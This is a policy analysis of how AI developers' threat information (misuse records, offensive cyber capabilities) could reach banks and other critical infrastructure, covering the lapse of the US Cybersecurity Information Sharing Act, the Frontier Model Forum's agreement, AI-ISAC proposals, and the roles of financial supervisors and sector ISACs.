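American companies that voluntarily share threat information rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act is in force through 11 December 2026 and will then lapse unless Congress renews it again. On 23 November, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave that expiry date.

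The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share signs of attack and defensive measures with each other and the federal government. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* lists its main protections. A company that follows the Act's rules is shielded from lawsuits over the sharing and from some antitrust claims. The public can't obtain the shared information through freedom of information requests, and regulators face limits on using it against the company. The American Public Power Association says the protections also cover public power utilities.

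The Act has had an unstable year:

- **30 September 2025.** It expired at the end of its original ten years.
- **12 November 2025.** Congress renewed it until 30 January 2026, after which it lapsed again for several days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026).
- **3 February 2026.** The President signed a renewal until 30 September. The law firm article *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* notes that it applied retroactively to the original expiry date.
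- **2 September 2026.** A stopgap funding law moved the expiry date to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

A longer renewal has support but no clear route through the Senate. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House put an extension to 2035 in its annual defence bill, and that 35 business associations, including groups for banks, energy and water companies, asked Congress to keep it. In July, the Senate failed to begin debate on its own version of the bill because of disputes unrelated to information sharing. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported in October that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wanted any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech.

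The February renewal retroactively covered the earlier gaps, but a lawyer advising a developer during a lapse can't know that Congress will do so again. Although sharing would remain legal in most cases, the developer would have less protection if a customer sued or a regulator asked questions, so it might hold back a warning.

Even while it is in force, the Act suits only some of the information developers have. It suits a server address or a malware sample, which is clearly a sign of attack. It is less suited to a finding that a new model can take over a weakly defended network, because that finding describes a capability, not a particular threat. The House bill would add a definition of AI to the Act, but Congress would help developers more by specifying which kinds of information about model misuse qualify.

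### Sharing among developers

The Frontier Model Forum, the association of AI developers, arranged an agreement in March 2025 under which its members privately share information about serious risks with each other. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May, names the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

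The brief argues that people confuse three activities. Information sharing is continuous and voluntary, and everyone both gives and receives. Incident reporting is usually a legal duty to tell an authority about a particular event. Incident response is the work of containing the damage. The Forum warns that companies will share less if telling peers about a worry can trigger a formal report. It also thinks reporting deadlines shouldn't assume that the company has found the cause.

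Both warnings are sensible and compatible with notifying victims quickly. But victims don't fit easily into the Forum's scheme. Its comparison table lists regulators and oversight bodies as the recipients of incident reports, and mentions affected parties only under response, where the developer's own teams usually lead and decide whom to involve.

Members may share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards
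- threats to the models themselves, such as attempts to steal them
- dangerous capabilities, including offensive cyber skills

A developer could therefore tell its five main competitors about a new hacking capability before any bank hears of it. The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information, such as improving safeguards, evaluating models and fixing their own systems, and warning an outside organisation isn't among them. The Forum says the first year led to concrete security improvements at member companies, but the brief gives no examples. The Forum plans to admit other developers and explore sharing with governments.

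Earlier promises to share information were even harder to check. In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) found that nobody had set up a way to monitor those commitments. The Forum could avoid this problem by publishing a few totals each year, such as how many warnings its members exchanged and how many led to a fix.

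### Who should belong to an AI-ISAC

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information sharing and analysis centre for AI threats, or AI-ISAC, under the Department of Homeland Security. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC not tied to a particular sector. *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (Nextgov/FCW, February 2026) reported that officials were still discussing the design with industry and wanted to avoid duplicating existing groups. A draft memo was also moving through the agencies, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

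The main dispute is about who should belong to the centre. Under the Action Plan, the centre would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, object that this includes organisations that use AI but not the companies that build it. They would add OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as members, along with large data centre operators and national security agencies. Companies would contribute incident reports and new attack methods, and the agencies what they know about particular attackers.

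Banerjee and Aarne make a good case for including developers, since nobody else can see the accounts and requests. But they are mainly concerned with people who attack or secretly alter AI models, and their proposed members include no banks, hospitals or water companies. If the government adopted either plan unchanged, threat information from a developer could still fail to reach a bank, because the Action Plan's centre might not include developers and Banerjee and Aarne's plan would leave out the defenders who need the information.

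Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among ways to improve AI security. The paper suggests a dedicated body, perhaps an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), for developers, large users of AI and governments. It would also collect reports of near misses. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, and they disclose that other recommendations could bring those companies business. Their examples don't include information sharing, so the conflict seems less serious here.

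A separate centre may not be necessary. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the information-sharing centre for technology companies, argues for using existing centres. It has an obvious interest in that approach, but a bank's security team already reads warnings from its own sector's centre and may not have time for another feed. Developers could join the existing centres as suppliers of information and send each warning to the sectors it concerns.

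The government may also bring developers into the existing system directly. According to CyberScoop, the Department of Homeland Security introduced a programme in July called ANCHOR-CI, which lets the director of CISA add individual companies to critical infrastructure sectors. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, expects the government eventually to designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic as critical infrastructure. Developers can already follow CISA's voluntary playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. Gold Eagle handles vulnerability findings, so it would not cover a warning about a thief's account.

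What AI-ISAC members are required to do matters more than membership itself, because a developer could join and share only its published reports. The rules should therefore specify which findings require a developer to warn an organisation, such as the organisation's name, network addresses or stolen data appearing in a banned account, and how soon the developer must do so.

### Objections to telling defenders more

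Customers expect developers to keep their conversations private. An automated filter may wrongly flag a security tester who does legitimate work for a bank, and a mistaken warning could damage his reputation. Developers can reduce this risk by having a person review each case and by sharing the malware or server address without the conversation or the customer's name. The 2015 Act already requires companies to remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. In some cases, privacy is also a reason to give notice. If a thief pastes a bank's stolen customer records into a model, the bank's customers are better off if the developer tells the bank.

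Developers also have commercial secrets to protect. A detailed account of how a company caught someone could reveal how its detection works or how attackers got around a safeguard. This is a reason to withhold the detection method, which a bank doesn't need anyway. Competitors would learn almost nothing about a model from a list of hostile addresses. Gekker and colleagues suggest anonymising and combining reports, and limiting who can see the more sensitive ones. Combined reports work well for showing trends but not for urgent warnings, because an organisation has to know that it is the target.

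Antitrust law is an obstacle to developers sharing information with each other, because competitors who do so may seem to be coordinating. Banerjee and Aarne warn that existing antitrust protections may not cover details of attacks on AI models, such as corrupted training data, and want an explicit exemption. Antitrust law is much less of a concern when a developer warns a bank, since the two don't compete. A developer worried about it could therefore start by warning defenders.

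The hardest objection to answer is that warnings can help attackers. A description of a successful misuse might teach others to copy it, and an attacker who learns that a warning lists their server will move to another one. If police are watching that server, the warning could ruin the investigation. Developers can limit copying by describing methods in the terms of ATT&CK, which is already public, and keeping the requests themselves private. To protect an investigation, a developer could first tell only the intended victims and agree with the police on a date for warning everyone else. Some attackers will still find out and move, but replacing servers and rewriting malware takes time, and defenders will have had a chance to prepare.

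## Supervisors and sector groups as channels

A developer that wanted to warn every bank privately about a new kind of attack would not know whom to call at most of them. Supervisors already have a contact at each bank, and so do sector groups, in which firms exchange warnings. Both responded quickly to Mythos Preview. By September 2026, Crisanto and colleagues had listed responses from financial authorities in 11 jurisdictions, including letters, speeches and new working groups. Most of these responses tell banks to act faster, but few include specific information to act on.

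### How far "act faster" can go

A supervisory expectation sets a standard of conduct, such as installing urgent patches within days, but a bank also needs information to decide what to do first. Suppose a bank has 400 critical patches waiting and can test 100 a week. If its supervisor expects faster patching, the board may pay for a second testing team, which would clear the queue in two weeks instead of four. But if the teams don't know which flaw attackers are using, they could patch it last and leave it open until the end of the second week.

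Much of the supervisors' advice is sound without such details. A bank should take unused systems off the internet and practise restoring its data whichever model attackers use. The advice is less helpful when two goals conflict. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, describes one such conflict in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). A bank with too many critical patches must either stay exposed while it tests them or test less and risk an outage. Telling the bank to patch faster doesn't resolve this conflict and may make an outage more likely.

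The table compares the main texts.

| Authority | Date in 2026 | What it wants | Information it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRA (Australia) | 30 April | Timely patching, better-informed boards, fallback plans | Weaknesses it found at large firms |
| FCA, Bank of England and Treasury (UK) | 15 May | Faster repairs, supplier checks, quick recovery | References to guidance |
| ESRB (EU) | 25 June, published 7 July | Closer supervision and EU access to new models | An analysis of the systemic risk |
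| ECB (euro area) | 7 July | An action plan from each large bank by 31 October | References to guidance, with a comparison of the plans to follow |
| Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC (US) | October | Answers about banks' use of AI | None reported |

The British statement, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury, is the clearest case of authorities conveying an expectation without sharing information. The three institutions judge that current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could do, but they name no model, vulnerable product or attacker. They add in a footnote that they don't intend to introduce new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) still reads the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. The footnote and the law firm can both be right, because the rules are the same but a bank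 that ignored the statement would find it harder to defend a monthly patching cycle after a break-in.

In the letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), Claudia Buch, who chairs the European Central Bank's Supervisory Board, asked large banks for plans with named responsibilities, resources and dates, and set a deadline. About 110 banks received the letter, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). For specifics, Buch referred banks to 13 publications by cyber agencies, supervisors and sector groups, none of them by an AI developer. She also suggested that national computer emergency response teams (CERTs) may have relevant threat intelligence.

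In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds, and in April 2026 it sent its findings to all the firms it supervises (APRA, 2026). Few of the firms it examined had tested how they would replace a critical AI supplier, and their contracts seldom covered incident notification or changes to a model. A smaller bank that finds the same gap in its own contracts can add a notification clause, and it will then hear about some incidents directly from the supplier. APRA also found that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries, which suggests that many directors had no independent account of what the models could do.

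In a speech on 24 June, APRA member Therese McCarthy Hockey said APRA expects organisations with early access to frontier models to share what they learn with their peers. MLex's *Australian regulator warns of urgent risk of frontier AI models for banks* (2026) reports that she also called on major banks to share advanced cyber capabilities with smaller institutions. APRA and the securities regulator, ASIC, held nine roundtables in June and July for more than 380 organisations. In ASIC's announcement, McCarthy Hockey said the two regulators had never before created forums for rapid information sharing across so much of the sector, and that more advanced firms were willing to share practical insights. With some 600 people attending, the roundtables suited general lessons but not details of an unpatched flaw.

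In the United States, the information mostly flowed from banks to regulators. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from 13 October, reports that the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC were asking banks whether they used Chinese models, whether AI agents helped to defend their networks, and how they could shut those agents down. The regulators had not yet told banks what to do. Their questions were about the banks' own use of AI, so even complete answers would reveal little about what attackers can do with it.

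### After the October deadline

The ECB should have had the banks' plans from November. Its supervisory teams are to discuss each plan with the bank and monitor progress. The ECB is also to compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks, though Buch did not say when. The comparison could be unusually informative because, as Pape notes in *ECB tells banks*, the ECB also supervises the euro-area subsidiaries of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. Three of those four groups had Mythos Preview by May. If their repair priorities differ from those of banks that never had the model, the other banks would benefit from knowing.

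The US government's warning about cryptography on 2 December came from security agencies, not from the three bank regulators.

It is too early to tell how much safer supervisors' pressure has made banks. People familiar with the authorities' thinking told Reuters that British supervisors were asking banks to use frontier AI to find flaws and patch them faster, and one of them said lenders were doing a good job so far. In the euro area, supervisors were asking banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and significant gaps remained at some firms. Crisanto and colleagues cite an FCA review of several firms, published in September, which found that the discovery of flaws was accelerating faster than firms' ability to respond. Supervisors' expectations can help firms respond if they persuade boards to pay for more staff, but they do less for a bank that has the staff and doesn't know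 which repairs are urgent.

### What sector groups pass on

In an ISAC such as FS-ISAC, a member that detects an attack can submit the attacker's internet addresses and a sample of the malware without revealing its name to other members. Analysts check the submission, add what they know from other cases and send out a warning. The warning carries a Traffic Light Protocol label that sets who may see it. "Red" means recipients may not pass it on, and "clear" means anyone may publish it.

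CrowdStrike said in October that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to attack South Korean banks. A bank in Manila that reads this in a newspaper learns only that such attacks happen. If the Korean banks sent the attacker's addresses to a sector group such as FS-ISAC, a member bank in Manila could search its own records for them the same day.

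FS-ISAC's public advice on frontier models is more general. Buch's reading list includes two of its advisories, one on preparing for AI-enabled vulnerability discovery and the other on suppliers. Members may receive much more in private, so public documents probably understate what the group shares.

The same is true of Britain's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), co-chaired by officials from the Bank of England and the trade association UK Finance. Its AI Taskforce published guidance labelled "clear" on 4 June. Attackers can read it too, so it could not safely include details of unpatched flaws or current investigations. A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) highlights its warning that repair times may have to shrink from weeks to days. Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) lists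 the recommended controls, including agreeing on emergency repair procedures in advance and planning for coordinated patching across connected systems.

Sector groups can coordinate patching, which a single bank can't do alone and a supervisor would have trouble doing by letter. If a payment system and 20 banks all need to update the same component, they can use the group to agree on a weekend and an order for the updates, and to tell one another when something breaks.

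Crisanto and colleagues describe three new groups that Asian authorities have set up: a task force in Hong Kong for the timely exchange of threat intelligence, a task force in Singapore that shares ways of using AI for defence and writes guidance, and a working group in Japan that aims for a common understanding of the threat. Of the three aims, Hong Kong's is the closest to giving banks threat information they could use the same day. The descriptions include no examples of warnings the groups have sent, so it is unclear how much progress the groups have made.

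| Group | Who takes part | Place for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| CMORG (UK) | Banks, market infrastructures, insurers, the Bank of England, the Treasury, the FCA and the National Cyber Security Centre | None in the membership described |
| FS-ISAC | Financial firms | A separate programme for critical suppliers |
| Task Force on AI-Driven Cyber Risks (Hong Kong) | Public and private experts | Not specified |
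| Taskforce on AI cyber security (Singapore) | The Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Association of Banks in Singapore | None mentioned |
| Public-private working group (Japan) | Financial institutions, technology firms, government agencies and the central bank | Possible as technology firms |

Google's cloud business has joined FS-ISAC's supplier programme, which gives one frontier model developer a link to the group. But cloud providers usually join to discuss the security of their cloud services, and membership doesn't commit Google to sharing test results or misuse records for its models.

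A sector group can do some of its work without a developer. A member with access to a restricted model can tell the others how well it found flaws in the member's code, and Anthropic has allowed Project Glasswing partners to share such findings since May. But only the developer can search its banned accounts for a particular bank's name. Banks may hesitate to discuss a break-in in front of a company that sells them software, so a group could let developers send warnings and answer questions without attending the members' own discussions.

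### Sharing under the Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives European banks a legal basis for information-sharing groups. Article 45 allows financial firms to exchange signs of attack, attackers' methods, alerts and defensive tools within trusted communities. Members must protect sensitive information, respect data protection and competition rules, and tell their supervisors when they join or leave.

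The Act lets each sharing arrangement define the roles of public authorities and technology suppliers. A group of banks could therefore invite a developer whose model they use, without waiting for a new law. However, Article 45 permits sharing but does not require it, and gives banks no right to information from a developer that declines. The article also mainly concerns threat information. A report that a new model can take over a weakly defended network may count as an alert, but banks would be wise to include capability information explicitly in their rules.

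Buch encourages banks to share threat intelligence, repair methods and details of vulnerabilities, preferably through existing arrangements. This is sensible because a new group would need months to build the trust that an older one already has. Small banks that belong to no group will need help joining one. Their supervisors can identify them because they won't have sent the notifications required of members.

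### Electricity, water and health

American power, water and health operators have their own information centres (E-ISAC, WaterISAC and Health-ISAC). Only some of these sectors also have a supervisor that could question a developer on the operators' behalf.

Electricity is the sector best placed to pass on warnings from developers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces security standards for the high-voltage grid, under the supervision of a federal commission, and also runs the sector's information-sharing center, E-ISAC. If a developer told NERC that its model could disrupt a certain type of control system, E-ISAC could pass the warning to grid operators the same day. NERC's standards often don't cover the companies that deliver power to homes, though many of these companies can still join E-ISAC.

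The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) leads federal work on the security of water systems, but has much less authority over their cyber defences. In 2023 it told states to include cyber security in their regular inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction within months, after several states and water associations challenged it in court. The EPA could still ask a developer for a briefing, but it would have to rely on states, associations and WaterISAC to pass on what it learned. A small town's waterworks may also have nobody whose job is to read the warnings.

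Hospitals answer to several agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services enforces rules on the security of patient data, and its Food and Drug Administration oversees the security of medical devices. Neither examines a hospital's overall resilience the way the OCC examines a bank's. Health-ISAC has one advantage over the banks' groups because device makers can be full members alongside hospitals. A hospital that hears of a flaw in an infusion pump can therefore discuss it with the company that has to patch it.

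In the EU, the NIS2 directive covers all three sectors and allows sharing arrangements similar to DORA's. It explicitly includes suppliers where relevant. Operators can also turn to national incident response teams, which serve many sectors. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has a similarly broad role and, as a member of CMORG, could pass a lesson from banking to a water company.

None of these sectors has a counterpart to the Financial Stability Board, which got Anthropic to agree to brief finance officials from many countries. The developers have instead approached operators directly, through Anthropic's June expansion and OpenAI's subsidies. Those programmes offer operators tools, but they don't give a sector a representative who can put difficult questions to the developer.

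In the United States, CISA is the most plausible candidate for that job. It works with every critical sector, and Executive Order 14409 already directs it to help small operators get security tools. After each major release, CISA could ask the developer the same few questions, such as whether the model had attacked industrial control systems in tests, and send the answers to all the sector centres. It would have to rely on developers to answer voluntarily, as would most bank supervisors.

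### The supervisor as intermediary

The best argument for using supervisors as intermediaries is that they can compare incidents across all the firms they oversee. If intruders got past the same monitoring product at three banks, each bank might blame its own settings, but a supervisor who read all three incident reports would suspect the product. A sector group could also notice the pattern, but only if the banks chose to report the incidents. Supervisors are also used to keeping secrets, since their examiners regularly read about weaknesses that banks have not yet fixed. A developer might reasonably prefer to tell one supervisor about a dangerous capability rather than 500 banks.

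Banks may be reluctant to tell a supervisor about problems that it could punish. In its April letter, APRA encouraged firms to raise unexpected AI risks early, but also warned that it would pursue enforcement where appropriate against firms that managed those risks badly. A bank that has just discovered a serious weakness might not report it until it has a plan to fix it. The Frontier Model Forum is concerned that developers may be reluctant to share information for the same reason.

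Supervisors can answer that they have tried to help. In its 26 May letter *Frontier AI* (2026), AFME, a European association of banks and other financial firms, welcomed the ECB's offer to consider short-term regulatory relief so that AFME's members could concentrate on urgent repairs. In July the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027. People familiar with British supervisors' thinking told Reuters that the authorities intended to work with industry instead of adding requirements.

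These concessions save work, but they don't protect a bank that admits a weakness. NERC protects utilities better by not letting its enforcement staff see what they tell E-ISAC. A bank supervisor could likewise have a separate unit receive voluntary warnings and remove the bank's name before anyone else sees them. The unit would need an exception for a bank in immediate danger, and the supervisor should publish that exception in advance so that banks know what they are agreeing to.

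Because of confidentiality, a supervisor generally can't tell one bank what it has learned about another, so it usually publishes findings without names. The FCA did this on 2 September, when it released observations that firms had reported to it, according to GRIP's *UK regulator’s multi-firm review*. One lesson in the summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2026) is that a model's findings are useful only if the firm can understand and act on them. A bank should know this before it buys a scanning tool.

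Such reviews take time. APRA examined firms in late 2025 and published its observations at the end of April 2026, too late for a list of hostile addresses to be useful. DORA allows a faster option, in which a supervisor sends anonymised information about similar threats to a bank that reports an incident. The EU also has a framework for exchanging information during a major cross-border cyber incident, but the ESRB describes it as a platform for financial authorities, so someone would still need to relay the warning to banks.

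Supervisors could shorten the delay by deciding beforehand which facts they may release without asking anyone. An attacker's address, the name of an exploited product and a temporary protection will rarely identify the victim. A CERT or an ISAC is still better equipped to send such facts outside working hours. Buch's letter implies a sensible division of work, in which supervisors compare how banks prepare and CERTs supply the threat intelligence.

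Supervisors outside the United States have little information of their own to pass on, and this is their hardest problem. In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the ESRB warns that EU institutions can't assume they will get early access to future models, because most developers and the governments that control access are elsewhere. The paper is itself an example of the problem. It is dated July but describes Project Glasswing as effectively halted by US export controls, which the US government had lifted by 1 July. The ESRB probably wrote that passage earlier, but banks need more current information. McCarthy Hockey's "sovereign access risk" therefore applies to supervisors as much as to the banks they oversee.

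Supervisors can bargain together, as they did when Andrew Bailey obtained a briefing for the Financial Stability Board. In July he called for stronger international coordination on testing models before release. The EU can also use its own laws. The ESRB notes that the AI Act covers general-purpose models on the EU market wherever the developer is based. DORA lets European authorities oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical, although their first list, from November 2025, included neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. Crisanto and colleagues report that the European Commission plans to set up its own evaluation capacity, covering cyber security, in 2027. This could eventually give supervisors an independent source of information, but it comes too late for the models banks faced in 2026.

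Until then, supervisors can learn from banks that have used the models, such as the American groups whose subsidiaries the ECB supervises. A subsidiary may not know what its parent found, and the parent may be unwilling to say. But the ECB could ask when it discusses the subsidiaries' action plans, and include anonymized answers in the conclusions it has promised to share with all the large banks.
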